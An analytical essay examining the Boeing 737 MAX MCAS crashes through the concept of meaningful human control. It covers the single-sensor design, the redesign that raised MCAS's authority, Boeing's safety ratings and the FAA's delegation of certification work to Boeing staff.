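# The Boeing 737 MAX MCAS accidents as a failure of distributed control

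## The aircraft, the automated function and the idea of human control

On October 29, 2018, Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX flying from Jakarta to Pangkal Pinang in Indonesia, crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, another 737 MAX, crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa for Nairobi, killing all 157 on board. In both accidents, which killed 346 people in total, software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) had repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor was sending it false data. Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX within days of the second crash, less than two years after it began carrying passengers.

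No one person or organization ran MCAS. Boeing designed it, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the aircraft that contained it, airlines trained the crews, mechanics maintained the sensors, and pilots had switches that could stop it. This division allows three accounts of the accidents. The first is that Boeing had control, because it decided what the software did. The second is that the pilots had control, because they could turn the software off. The third is that nobody had adequate control, because each party held only part of it. Choosing among these accounts requires some knowledge of the aircraft and a definition of control precise enough to show when somebody lacks it.

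### Why Boeing built the 737 MAX

The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967, and the MAX was its twelfth derivative. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) gives the fullest history of the decision to build it. The Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote the report after an 18-month investigation. In December 2010 Airbus, Boeing's chief competitor, launched the A320neo, an existing airliner with new engines that were expected to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15 percent. Boeing was at first inclined to replace the 737 altogether. James Albaugh, who ran its commercial airplane division, told employees in January 2011 that he did not think Boeing would put new engines on it. That spring the head of American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade, reportedly telephoned Boeing's chief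 executive to say that he was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus. By August Boeing had announced a 737 with new engines. One industry analyst estimated that this would cost about $3 billion, compared with some $10 billion for a new aircraft.

A re-engined 737 also needed only an amended type certificate, which is the regulator's approval of a changed version of an older aircraft design. Boeing applied in January 2012, and the FAA granted the certificate in March 2017. By then Boeing had more than 3,600 orders.

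The 737 sits low because it was designed in the 1960s, when passengers often boarded by stairs and ground crews lifted bags into the hold by hand. On the previous generation, the 737 NG, the engines cleared the ground by 17 inches, compared with 29 on Boeing's 757. The MAX's larger engines would not fit in the same place, so Boeing mounted them farther forward and higher up, and lengthened the nose gear by about 8 inches. The new position changed how the aircraft behaved when its wings met the air at a steep angle.

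### How pilots control the aircraft, and what MCAS was for

The angle of attack (AOA) is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. It differs from the angle of the nose above the horizon, so an aircraft that is sinking with its nose level can have a high angle of attack. Lift increases with the angle of attack up to a point. Past that point, the air no longer follows the upper surface of the wing and much of the lift disappears. This is a stall, and the usual remedy is to lower the nose. On the 737 MAX, a small vane on each side of the nose turns with the airflow and measures the angle of attack.

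Pilots raise and lower the nose in two ways. Pulling or pushing the control column moves the elevators, hinged surfaces at the back of the horizontal tail, and the pilot feels a force resisting the movement. For longer-lasting adjustments, pilots tilt the horizontal stabilizer, the large tail surface to which the elevators are attached. They use switches on the control wheel that run an electric motor, or turn a wheel in the cockpit by hand. The stabilizer's setting, called trim, holds the nose up or down without steady force on the column. The stabilizer is more powerful than the elevators. The FAA (2020) concluded in its final review of the aircraft that several MCAS commands in a row could move the stabilizer so far that a crew could not compensate with the elevators alone.

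US regulations require that a pilot near a stall has to pull hard on the control column to raise the nose further. The FAA (2020) explained in a preliminary version of its review that the new engines made the column feel lighter than the rules allow in a few conditions, such as the approach to a stall and hard maneuvering. Airliners do not normally fly in those conditions, but test pilots have to for certification. One certification test is a tightening high-speed turn, in which pilots of the MAX felt the resistance decrease as they pulled. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing's engineers first considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, but these did not solve the problem satisfactorily, and Boeing turned to software.

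MCAS was an addition to the Speed Trim System, software already on the 737 NG that adjusts the stabilizer as the speed changes. It operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. If the angle of attack passed a threshold, MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down at 0.27 degrees per second, and the pilot had to pull harder to keep the nose where it was. MCAS moved the stabilizer further at low speed, because a tail surface has less effect in slower air. The limit, which Boeing had raised during development, was 2.5 degrees, and a movement of that size took a little over nine seconds. Once the angle of attack fell again, MCAS undid the movement.

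Either pilot could counter MCAS with the electric trim switches, but the original software could start again five seconds after the pilot let go. To stop it for good, the crew had to use the two cutout switches between the pilots' seats, which remove electrical power from the stabilizer trim motor. After that, they could trim only by hand.

In explaining the purpose of MCAS, the House committee's staff stress the risk that the new engines would pitch the aircraft up into a stall, while the FAA stresses the feel of the column. The difference affects how one judges the design, because a device that prevents stalls is dangerous mainly when it fails to act, while one that adjusts column feel in rare maneuvers is dangerous mainly when it acts at the wrong time. The FAA's version has better support. Tests after the accidents confirmed that the aircraft's basic stall characteristics met the rules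 with and without MCAS, although the aircraft needed MCAS to meet the rules on column force. *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020), from an FAA board whose members had no part in the original certification, likewise describes the Speed Trim System, which includes MCAS, as improving handling at certain speeds and angles of attack.

### Who controlled what

By law, the manufacturer makes the design decisions and shows that they comply with the regulations. The FAA then decides whether to certify the aircraft, though it delegates part of the checking to the manufacturer's employees. Under international rules, the United States, as the country responsible for the design, must give other governments the safety information they need, and each country that registers a 737 MAX is responsible for that aircraft's continued airworthiness. The FAA acknowledged that each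 of these countries would decide whether to let the MAX fly again after the grounding.

| Party | What it formally controlled | When it could act |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's engineers | Which sensors MCAS used, and its authority: how far, how fast and how often it could move the stabilizer | Years before a flight, and in later redesigns |
| Boeing's managers | Budget, schedule, approval of the design, and what Boeing told regulators and customers | Throughout |
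| Suppliers | Software written to Boeing's requirements; the AOA sensors and the instructions for repairing them | Before delivery and during repairs |
| FAA | The type certificate, pilot training requirements for US airlines, and orders to change or ground the aircraft | Before certification, and after any sign of danger |
| Foreign regulators | Whether aircraft on their own registers could fly, and on what conditions | From the aircraft's arrival in their country |
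| Airlines | Purchases, optional equipment, training and maintenance | Months to days before a flight |
| Mechanics | Repair, installation and testing of the sensors | Days or hours before a flight |
| Pilots | The column, the trim switches and the cutout switches | Minutes or seconds |

The people near the top of this list controlled the design of MCAS. Those at the bottom could turn the function off or give it a working sensor, but they could not change what it did when the sensor was wrong.

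### Meaningful human control

Having a switch within reach gives a person only weak control. Philosophers developed a stronger notion of control in a debate about weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. Campaigners and governments wanted such weapons to stay under "meaningful human control" but had no detailed theory of what that meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) offered one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argued that a person may be present and able to affect some part of a process, yet lack the information or the options to affect the part that matters, as when someone's whole task is to push a button when a light goes on. On their account, control is meaningful when the system's behavior responds to human reasons and people can rightly be held responsible for it. They set two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing.

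Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the reasons or the facts had been different, the system would have behaved differently to match. The mercury in a thermometer tracks the temperature of a room. It does not track humidity, as Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022) point out in *Meaningful human control*, since the air can grow damp at a constant temperature without moving the mercury. A system can also appear to track one thing while it tracks another. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies and got new pictures right every time. It was detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, and would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf. MCAS similarly responded to the reading of a vane, which matched the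 angle of attack as long as the vane worked.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open whose reasons count. A system may be under meaningful human control because it tracks the reasons of designers or legislators rather than those of its operator. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener et al., 2026) takes up this question by distinguishing proximal reasons, which are narrow and close to the action, from distal ones, such as plans, values and institutional norms. A self-driving car can respond correctly to every reason to slow down or yield and still fail to follow its driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. In an airliner, the regulator's reason for wanting a heavy column near a stall is distal, and the pilot's reason for pulling on it at a given moment is proximal. MCAS put the regulator's reason into effect by making the column harder to pull.

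Tracing means that the system's behavior leads back to at least one of its designers or users who understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what its effects may be. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. The standard example is a drunk driver. He may be incapable of driving properly at the moment of the crash, but his responsibility traces back to his earlier choice to drink when he knew that he would drive. If someone had secretly drugged his tea, responsibility would trace back to that person instead.

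A pilot has some duty to check, or have others check, that the aircraft will let him do what he ought to do. He cannot redo the work of every engineer, inspector and mechanic, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that when one of them has failed, responsibility may trace back to that person and not to the pilot. They also describe a case in which responsibility traces back to nobody. The programmers of a weapon know its limits well but do not feel responsible for its use, because they assume that is the commanders' job. The commanders accept responsibility for its use but overestimate the weapon, because they were poorly trained. Nobody means any harm, but no individual both understands the weapon's limits and accepts responsibility for its use.

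Critics have called meaningful human control an ill-defined concept, and tracking does leave much to judgment, including how much responsiveness is enough. Tracing is easier to apply to a past event, because emails, test reports and manuals show what particular people knew. But no single person understands a whole airliner, so if tracing strictly required such a person, every modern aircraft would fail the condition, including the very safe ones. It seems more sensible to apply the condition to one function and one hazard at a time. Somebody has to understand what MCAS will do when its sensor fails, but that person need not also understand the cabin pressure system. This fits the reading in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), which notes that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tailored their account to systems that many people build and use, and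 that only some of those people need to meet the conditions.

### Distributed control and three questions about it

Distributed control is control divided among several parties. Commercial aviation could hardly work any other way. Designers can spend years analyzing a failure that a crew would have only seconds to handle, and a mechanic on the ground can check a vane's reading by holding the vane at a known angle, which no pilot can do in the air. Division also gives one party the chance to catch another's mistake. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention the collision-avoidance systems that steer airliners apart when they come dangerously close. Pilots defer to the system by default in a split-second emergency, and policies set out when they may overrule it, for example when the pilot of the other aircraft is obviously overriding his own. Designers, policy writers and crews share control,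 which is probably safer than leaving everything to the crews.

Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, describes automated driving in the same terms, with regulators and vehicle designers exerting control from a distance and the driver from close by. Calvert also takes up Ekelhof's 2019 argument about weapons, that human control does not need a direct link to the machine. So the number of parties involved in MCAS is not evidence that control failed. The danger in dividing control is that one party may rely on a check that another is not making, or may hold a fact that never reaches the party able to use it.

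Asking each party three questions reveals such failures. All three derive from the tracing condition, which requires people along the chain who are able and motivated to prevent a bad outcome. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven intended the condition as more than a way to find someone to blame afterward.

Nobody can prevent an outcome without some power over its causes. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues turn this into a rule for designers: the responsibility people assign to someone should be in proportion to that person's ability and authority to control the system. Formal authority can exist without the practical ability to use it. For example, a regulator may have the legal power to refuse a design but too few engineers to examine it.

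*What did it know?* This question concerns the requirement of understanding. Being in a position to understand is enough to meet that requirement, so the question covers what a party could reasonably have found out as well as what it had in its files. It also covers what each party believed about its own role. An engineer who knows of a hazard but thinks it is someone else's responsibility is in the same position as the programmers in the weapons case.

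Responsibility depends partly on whether there was time to act. A drunk driver is responsible because he knew the danger while he could still have chosen differently. A designer may have years to make such a choice, while a pilot may run out of time before he has worked out what is wrong. After the first crash, Boeing and the regulators had a little over four months in which they could have changed or grounded the aircraft before the second.

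A party had adequate control over a hazard only if all three answers were favorable for it at the same time. When they were favorable for different parties, the outcome depended on whether and how soon the party that knew about the hazard told the party that could act on it.

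## The design: a stronger function that relied on one sensor

### From high-speed turns to low-speed stalls

Boeing first designed MCAS only for tightening high-speed turns. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, this version acted only when sensors measured both a high angle of attack and a high G-force, the load that presses people into their seats in a tight turn. It could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees, which took a little over two seconds at 0.27 degrees per second.

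By March 2016 Boeing's test pilots had found that the aircraft also handled poorly near a stall at low speed. Engineers proposed extending MCAS to cover this, and on March 30 they presented the redesign in Everett, Washington, to the leaders of the 737 MAX program. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the program, and Michael Teal, its chief project engineer, approved it.

The redesign raised the limit on each movement from 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees. Boeing's specification sheets give the lower figure in July 2015 and the higher one on the day of the approval. Flight data support the higher figure. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reports in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) that the first automatic movement lasted ten seconds on the Lion Air flight and nine on the Ethiopian one, about the time a 2.5-degree movement takes.

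The NTSB's list of triggers for the delivered version of MCAS includes no G-force condition. Slowing toward a stall in level flight produces no unusual load, so that condition would have kept MCAS off where Boeing now wanted it to work. But the condition had also protected against a broken vane, which can falsely show a high angle of attack during an ordinary climb. The load is normal in such a climb, so the first version would presumably have stayed off. In the delivered version, a false reading from one vane was enough to activate MCAS. The aircraft had two vanes, but MCAS read only one on each flight and switched to the other for the next.

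The FAA invited experts from NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to join its own staff in reviewing the certification. Their report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), describes MCAS's change from a "relatively benign system" to a "much more aggressive" one. The covering letter raises the question of whether poor communication helped hide the risk of designing software for one situation and then modifying it for another.

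### How repeated activations add up

The 2.5-degree limit applied to each movement separately. As the FAA explained after the accidents, every MCAS command moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount, regardless of its current position. Even a brief tap on the trim switch reset MCAS, allowing it to move the stabilizer again five seconds later. The cycle would normally end once the nose came down and the vane's reading fell, but if the vane was stuck at a high reading, the cycle could keep repeating.

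If a crew trims back a fraction *r* of each movement, the stabilizer is 2.5 × [1 + (*n* − 1)(1 − *r*)] degrees from its starting position at the end of the *n*th activation. The last column of the table applies the same formula to the old limit, assuming that the first version would have repeated in the same way.

| Share of each movement the crew trims back | After 1 activation | After 2 | After 3 | After 5 | After 5, with the old 0.6-degree limit |
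|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 2.5° | 2.5° | 2.5° | 2.5° | 0.6° |
| Four-fifths | 2.5° | 3.0° | 3.5° | 4.5° | 1.1° |
| Half | 2.5° | 3.75° | 5.0° | 7.5° | 1.8° |
| Almost none (a tap on the switch) | 2.5° | 5.0° | 7.5° | 12.5° | 3.0° |

These calculations assume full-size movements, which MCAS made only at low speed, and ignore the mechanical stop at the end of the stabilizer's travel, but they still show how little margin a crew had. Indonesian investigators found in a simulator that the control column became too heavy to move after two uncorrected activations, which moved the stabilizer 5 degrees in total. A crew that trimmed back half of each movement would reach 5 degrees on the third activation, roughly a minute after the first began, and one that trimmed back four-fifths would reach it on the sixth. Under the old limit, even a crew that only tapped the switch would have reached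 it no earlier than the ninth.

Satcom Guru's *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019), an analysis on an aviation blog, argues that repetition gave a malfunctioning MCAS unlimited authority, so Boeing should have rated the malfunction as more dangerous. Boeing had already told the FAA in December 2018 that its engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activation during development and judged it no worse than a single activation. That judgment is correct only in the first row of the table, where the crew trims back every movement completely.

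### How Boeing rated a false activation

A safety assessment is the manufacturer's analysis of how a system can fail. For each function, engineers consider what would happen if it stopped working or acted at the wrong time, and classify the effect as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The class determines how rare the failure must be. The usual limits are one in 100,000 flight hours for a major failure, one in 10 million for a hazardous one and one in a billion for a catastrophic one. FAA guidance also rules out designs in which the failure of one part can cause a catastrophe.

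Boeing rated a false activation of MCAS as major in the normal flight envelope, the range of speeds and maneuvers expected in ordinary service. The NTSB describes this class as covering failures that reduce the crew's control of the aircraft or increase their workload. The rating also meant that Boeing did not have to do two further analyses, which were required only for hazardous and catastrophic failures, according to the Indonesian findings reprinted by the trade publication AirInsight. One starts from each part and works out what would happen if it broke. The other starts from a dangerous event and works back to everything that could cause it. Either could have shown that a broken vane might put the aircraft into a dive. The investigators thought that more rigorous analysis could have exposed significant problems in the design, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Boeing Max design and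 pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019).

The major rating also meant that Boeing did not have to give MCAS a second sensor. So the choice of one vane depended on the rating, and the rating depended on what Boeing expected pilots to do. In 2019 Boeing gave the NTSB its reasons:

- Pilots would readily notice a false activation, because the trim wheel in the cockpit would turn, the flight path would change or the column would grow heavier.
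- They could return to level flight with the column alone or with the trim switches.
- If the movement continued, they would recognize a runaway stabilizer, a failure that 737 pilots already knew, and follow the procedure for it, which includes using the cutout switches.

Boeing also assumed that pilots would re-trim immediately to relieve any heavy force on the column, and that responding would not take exceptional skill or strength. Its best defense is probably that it used the same assumptions for all its aircraft and that they were consistent with FAA rules and guidance. But general guidance on flight controls could not establish that pilots would recognize this particular failure. The assumption about skill and strength also fails once MCAS has acted several times, because the elevators alone cannot then hold the nose up.

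Boeing did give a higher rating, hazardous, to a runaway during the high-speed turn. Bergstra and Burgess (2020), in *Candidate Software Process Flaws for the Boeing 737 Max MCAS Algorithm*, point out that this rating is odd for a function meant to improve handling. If losing the function does little harm but a false activation is hazardous, the function is more dangerous than the problem it fixes. This argument would not work for a device that prevents stalls, because losing it could also be fatal. It applies to MCAS because the better evidence is that Boeing needed it for the feel of the column.

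### The seconds allowed for a response

Boeing expected pilots to react in three seconds, according to the Los Angeles Times, or four, according to the House committee, perhaps because only the longer figure includes the time needed to notice the problem. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies supporting the FAA guidance behind these numbers and noted that pilots in real accidents may take much longer.

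As first designed, MCAS would finish its 0.6-degree movement and stop before the crew had to do anything, so a difference of a second or two in their reaction time hardly mattered. After the redesign, a crew that reacted in four seconds would face a movement of about 1.1 degrees, and one that took ten seconds would face the full 2.5.

Boeing had evidence from the start of the program that some pilots reacted slowly. In simulator sessions in 2012, test pilots faced a stabilizer that ran nose-down during the high-speed turn until they stopped it. One pilot, with good teamwork in the cockpit, reacted in about four seconds. Another took more than ten seconds to use the cutout switches, could not stop the aircraft from going too fast, and judged the result catastrophic. On November 1, 2012, an engineer emailed two test pilots to ask whether training and knowledge of the system would make crews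 quick enough for Boeing to rate the failure hazardous, or whether Boeing should "step up to catastrophic" because some pilots would not recognize the problem in time.

Boeing settled on a rating of "hazardous." Six versions of its specification sheet for MCAS, from July 2015 to June 2018, repeated that a typical pilot reaction took about four seconds and that a reaction of more than ten seconds was catastrophic. Boeing has found no record of giving the FAA any of these sheets. It later removed MCAS from the pilots' manual, which left pilots without some of the knowledge the engineer had asked about.

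One of the professional test pilots in the simulator reacted too slowly, though a couple of pilots cannot show how often airline crews would do the same. The test was harsher than MCAS as Boeing then specified it, because the stabilizer moves 2.7 degrees in ten seconds at MCAS's normal rate, while the specified limit would have stopped it after 0.6 degrees. After the redesign, one ordinary activation at low speed moved the stabilizer almost 2.7 degrees. The same movement has less effect at lower airspeed, so the old result did not apply directly to the new design, but it gave Boeing good reason to repeat the test with the new limit and a slow pilot.

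Boeing redid some of this work after the redesign. According to an NTSB footnote, pilots re-evaluated the hazards in a motion simulator and left the rating unchanged. Accounts differ on what the simulator tests covered. Boeing told the NTSB that they had included false activation up to MCAS's maximum authority. But according to the aviation news site AirlineRatings, the Indonesian investigators noted that Boeing had not simulated the full 2.5 degrees at low speed or looked at repeated false activations. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had also not updated the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to describe the low-speed function. The Indonesian report similarly found that the new limit allowed much more movement than the original assessment specified, as the Anchorage Daily News reported in *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737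 MAX design, certification* (2019).

The simulator tests had another gap, unrelated to the redesign, because Boeing imitated a false activation by moving the stabilizer directly instead of feeding MCAS a false reading. The test pilots felt the column grow heavier and saw the trim wheel turn, but nothing else went wrong. A vane that reads too high also sets off the stick shaker, a device that rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and makes the captain's and first officer's instruments disagree about airspeed and altitude. Those warnings have their own checklists. The NTSB compared Boeing's assumptions with what crews did on the two accident flights and on an earlier Lion Air flight that had the same fault and landed safely. The three crews responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed.

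### One sensor or two

Angle-of-attack vanes stick out of the fuselage near the nose, where birds and airport equipment can hit them. The House committee cites CNN's count of at least 216 reports to the FAA since 2004 of vanes that failed or had to be repaired, replaced or adjusted. Bloomberg counted at least 140 cases of damage on US aircraft since the early 1990s. Neither count includes the number of flights involved, so neither gives a failure rate, but designers clearly needed to plan for false readings.

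A second vane can reduce either false activations or missed ones, depending on how the software uses it. Bergstra and Burgess, who had no access to Boeing's data, show this with a simple model. The version here corrects some slips in their algebra and uses invented numbers. Suppose that each vane is faulty on one flight in 100,000, independently of the other, and that a faulty vane is as likely to read too high as too low. Let *p* be the chance that a vane falsely reads above the threshold, and *q* the chance that it falsely reads below it when the angle of attack really is high. Both are then 1 in 200,000.

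| How MCAS uses the vanes | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of a missed alarm |
|---|---|---|
| It reads one vane | *p*, or 1 in 200,000 | *q*, or 1 in 200,000 |
| Either vane can trigger it | 2*p* − *p*², or about 1 in 100,000 | *q*², or 1 in 40 billion |
| Both vanes must read high | *p*², or 1 in 40 billion | 2*q* − *q*², or about 1 in 100,000 |

MCAS should have activated only when both vanes indicated a high angle of attack, because its purpose was to adjust the feel of the column. Letting either vane trigger it would suit a device that prevents stalls. The case for requiring both is stronger than the table suggests, because a false activation can happen on any flight, while a missed one matters only on the rare flight that reaches a high angle of attack.

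The figure of 1 in 40 billion is too optimistic, since ice or a shared maintenance mistake could affect both vanes together. If one fault in a hundred affected both in the same way, the chance of a false alarm would be about 1 in 20 million, a hundred times lower than with one vane. Assuming each flight lasts an hour, the single vane in this example meets the limit for a major failure but exceeds the limit for a hazardous failure by a factor of 50. Two vanes that must agree meet both limits. On these numbers, rating the failure one class higher would have required the second sensor.

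Bergstra and Burgess also suggest that the best reason Boeing could have had for using one vane was that a cross-check would have switched MCAS off too often. In the example, the vanes would disagree on about one flight in 50,000. They know of no evidence that Boeing reasoned this way, and switching MCAS off seems to do little harm, because a crew would notice the difference only in maneuvers that airliners hardly ever make. In notes from a Boeing meeting in May 2014, the loss of MCAS is rated as minor if a light alerted the crew and as major if nothing did.

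A Boeing design memo of November 2012 includes a mock-up of a cockpit light that would have come on if MCAS failed to activate. Boeing dropped the light, and its chief engineer for commercial airplanes, John Hamilton, later explained that the existing warning light for the Speed Trim System already served this purpose. This was a fair reason for not adding a second light, although the speed trim system is also described in the 2014 notes as "not all that reliable". The House committee rightly treats the decision as a lost chance to tell pilots that MCAS existed. But the light probably would not have come on during the accident flights, because MCAS did activate, in response to false data.

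Boeing had already built a more cautious MCAS. The US Air Force's KC-46 tanker, which Boeing derived from its 767 airliner, has a function of the same name that uses at least two angle-of-attack sensors. It moves the stabilizer only once per activation, has limited power to push the nose down, and stops when the pilot pulls back on the control column. The tanker shows that Boeing could use two sensors and prevent MCAS from moving the stabilizer repeatedly, although the settings for a tanker would not have suited the 737 MAX unchanged. Boeing's corrected software for the 737 MAX includes both protections.

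### Questions inside Boeing, and the approval

Daniels and Tudor, two software specialists quoted in *The Boeing 737 MAX 8 Crashes* (Appicharla, 2023), argue that the software carried out its requirements correctly and that the fault was in the requirements rather than the programming. Boeing's broader goals for MCAS were sound. They required that it not interfere with the crew's flying in any objectionable way or hinder recovery from a dive, but the detailed design allowed it to do both. Appicharla objects that blaming only the requirements leaves out the people and organization behind them. The emails that the House committee obtained support this objection, since they show that several Boeing employees asked about the faults that later mattered.

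On December 17, 2015, three months before the redesign, an engineer asked whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA sensor failures" or whether "some checking" took place. The answer was that no checking took place, and Boeing kept the design. The engineer was also an authorized representative, an employee who approves some of the manufacturer's work on the FAA's behalf.

On June 13, 2016, after the redesign, a test pilot flying a low-speed maneuver found that MCAS kept undoing his trim. An engineer saw in the flight data that MCAS was making the aircraft oscillate and recommended a formal problem report, which one of the pilots filed. Two days later, an engineer asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack or speed data were faulty. A colleague replied that MCAS "shuts down immediately". This was wrong, at least for an angle-of-attack vane that failed by reading too high. Another engineer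 asked whether the trim problem affected safety or only certification. The reply, on June 20, was that it was not a safety issue, except that a pilot could fight MCAS and over time end up with the stabilizer badly out of position.

Boeing's engineers met on June 22 to settle these points. They raised the angle of attack at which MCAS would start to address the test pilot's complaint, a change described in the minutes as an easy fix. They also discussed what would happen if a vane failed and read too high. They concluded that other systems, such as the stick shaker, would also react to the failure, that MCAS would have a small effect in comparison, and that no redesign was necessary. Boeing later told the committee that the engineers had relied on their collective judgment that crews could manage the problem with familiar techniques.

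Pilots took part in that judgment, and the group considered the right failure. But the participants treated the other warnings as a reason to worry less about MCAS, even though those warnings would also compete for the crew's attention. They also called the effect small, which made sense for one activation with prompt trimming but not for the series of activations that the June 20 reply had just described. Boeing recorded the reasoning in an email summary and left it out of the formal certification documents, so people outside the discussion had little opportunity to challenge it.

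Teal, who had approved the redesign in March, told the committee's staff in 2020 that he had not known at the time that MCAS used a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in the simulator. Leverkuhn had not known about the simulator result either. Engineers reported to the heads of their own specialties and not directly to Teal, who said that none of them worked for him but all of them did. He argued that the aircraft was safe because Boeing had followed its process in designing and certifying it.

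Teal had to rely on specialists, because a chief engineer cannot know every detail of an airliner. But he was approving a change to MCAS itself, and the danger of a false activation depended on the function's single sensor and its ability to activate repeatedly. Someone in his position could have learned both facts by asking. The specialists knew more of the relevant facts, but this knowledge was divided among them, and the engineer who believed that MCAS would shut down was wrong about a central fact. Boeing as a company had the power to change the design, the information that showed why it should, and about a year between the redesign and certification in which to act. The committee's records do not identify any one person at Boeing who had all three.

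## Certification: how Boeing staff approved work on the regulator's behalf

Certification gave people outside Boeing a chance to put these facts together. But the law lets the FAA appoint a manufacturer's employees to determine on its behalf whether parts of a design meet the regulations. By 2016 the FAA had delegated 87 percent of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing, including the plans that covered MCAS, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*, a trade press account of a government audit.

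### How delegation works

Delegation is older than the FAA. The government appointed its first designees, doctors who examined pilots, in 1927, and added engineers after a 1938 law. In 1973 Congressman Jack Brooks complained that "it appears the regulated are regulating themselves." The head of the FAA replied that the agency needed private industry's technical skill, and the system stayed as it was. In 2012 and 2018 Congress passed laws instructing the FAA to delegate more. This history comes from the *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020). The Special Committee to review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process consisted of five aviation safety experts whom the Secretary of Transportation appointed after the accidents.

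Boeing engineers acted for the FAA as early as the 707 program in the 1950s. They served as individual designees, a role in which an FAA adviser now observes and rates each person's work. In 2009 Boeing moved to Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which the FAA authorizes the company and the company chooses its authorized representatives, also known as unit members. The FAA supervises the selection process. An engineer needs eight years of increasingly responsible experience to qualify. In early 2020 Boeing had 1,399 representatives, 1,004 in engineering and the rest in manufacturing.

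Boeing still pays the representatives, but they are legally separate from the company when they make a finding for the FAA. Boeing must shield them from pressure over budgets and schedules and keep their other duties from interfering.

Only the FAA can grant exemptions, write special rules for unusual designs, depart from its own policy, or accept a feature as equally safe when it does not strictly comply with a rule. It must also handle new or unproven technology itself, so whether a feature counts as new helps determine who examines it. The FAA relies heavily on the manufacturer's early description of the design to decide whether a feature is new.

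The FAA's Boeing Aviation Safety Oversight Office made the findings that the agency had kept for itself and supervised Boeing's representatives. The Joint Authorities Technical Review counted 45 people in the office in 2019, including 24 engineers, six of them senior. Two technical staff covered each Boeing program, and some were new engineers with little certification experience. Boeing had about 30 representatives for every person in the office, compared with between five and six designees per employee across the FAA's whole aircraft certification service. The comparison somewhat overstates the office's burden, because flight-test and pilot-training specialists from elsewhere in the FAA also worked on Boeing aircraft.

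Boeing and the FAA divided the certification of the 737 MAX into 93 detailed plans. At first the FAA kept 58 and delegated 35. It also kept 67 of the 129 flight-test plans. It delegated more as the project went on, which is normal in a large program. FAA policy is to delegate more as its engineers become familiar with a design and confident in the people handling it.

### Old rules for a changed aircraft

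The FAA regularly tightens its design rules. A new aircraft must meet the latest version of each, but a changed version of an older aircraft does not always have to. Under the changed product rule, the manufacturer must show that the changed parts, and any parts affected by the changes, meet the rules in force on the date it applies. It may use an older rule if a change is not significant, a part is not affected, or meeting the latest rule would be impractical or add little to safety. The 737 MAX therefore met a mixture of rules, some dating from the original 737's certification in 1967.

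In June 2013 Boeing argued to the FAA that installing a central crew-alerting system on the MAX would be impractical, partly because of the expense, and the FAA allowed an exception. Such systems display faults and help pilots decide which to deal with first, and most newly designed airliners have had one since 1982. The 737 is now the only Boeing airliner family without one. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure suggests that such a system might have reduced the crews' confusion in both accidents. This is plausible, since a single faulty vane set off several warnings at once, although a ranked list of warnings would not necessarily have identified the vane as their common cause.

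The exception also weakened a second rule, which requires manufacturers to show that trained pilots can safely use each piece of cockpit equipment, both alone and in combination with other equipment. This rule depends on the alerting rule, so the FAA could not fully apply it to an aircraft with the old alerting system, but the official certification record gives the impression that it applied to the whole aircraft. Boeing did not identify MCAS as something that had to comply with the rule, and nobody designed tests under the rule to see how pilots would cope with MCAS.

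The changed product rule had another weakness, which probably mattered more. It directs attention to whatever a change affects. MCAS did not affect the angle-of-attack vanes, which were the same as on the 737 NG, but a false reading from them could now move the stabilizer. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that certification also cover "areas affecting a change."

The Special Committee defended the use of amended certificates. It asked experts across the industry whether the MAX would have received closer scrutiny, or been safer, if it had been certified as a new type, and all of them said no. They may well be right about MCAS, which was a change and so needed examination under either kind of certificate. Their answer is harder to accept for crew alerting, because a new aircraft would have had to meet the current rule or obtain a formal exemption.

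### How MCAS went through the process

When Boeing applied for the amended certificate, it listed 12 significant changes, from new engines to a reshaped tail cone. MCAS came under the eleventh entry, "System revisions."

In June 2013 Boeing employees discussed how to present MCAS. They worried that emphasizing it as a new function would raise costs and, in the words of a June 7 internal email, lead to "a greater certification and training impact." They planned to describe it as part of the speed trim function instead. An authorized representative agreed, and the House committee found no evidence that the representative told the FAA about the discussion. Five months later Boeing and the FAA settled the master plan for certification.

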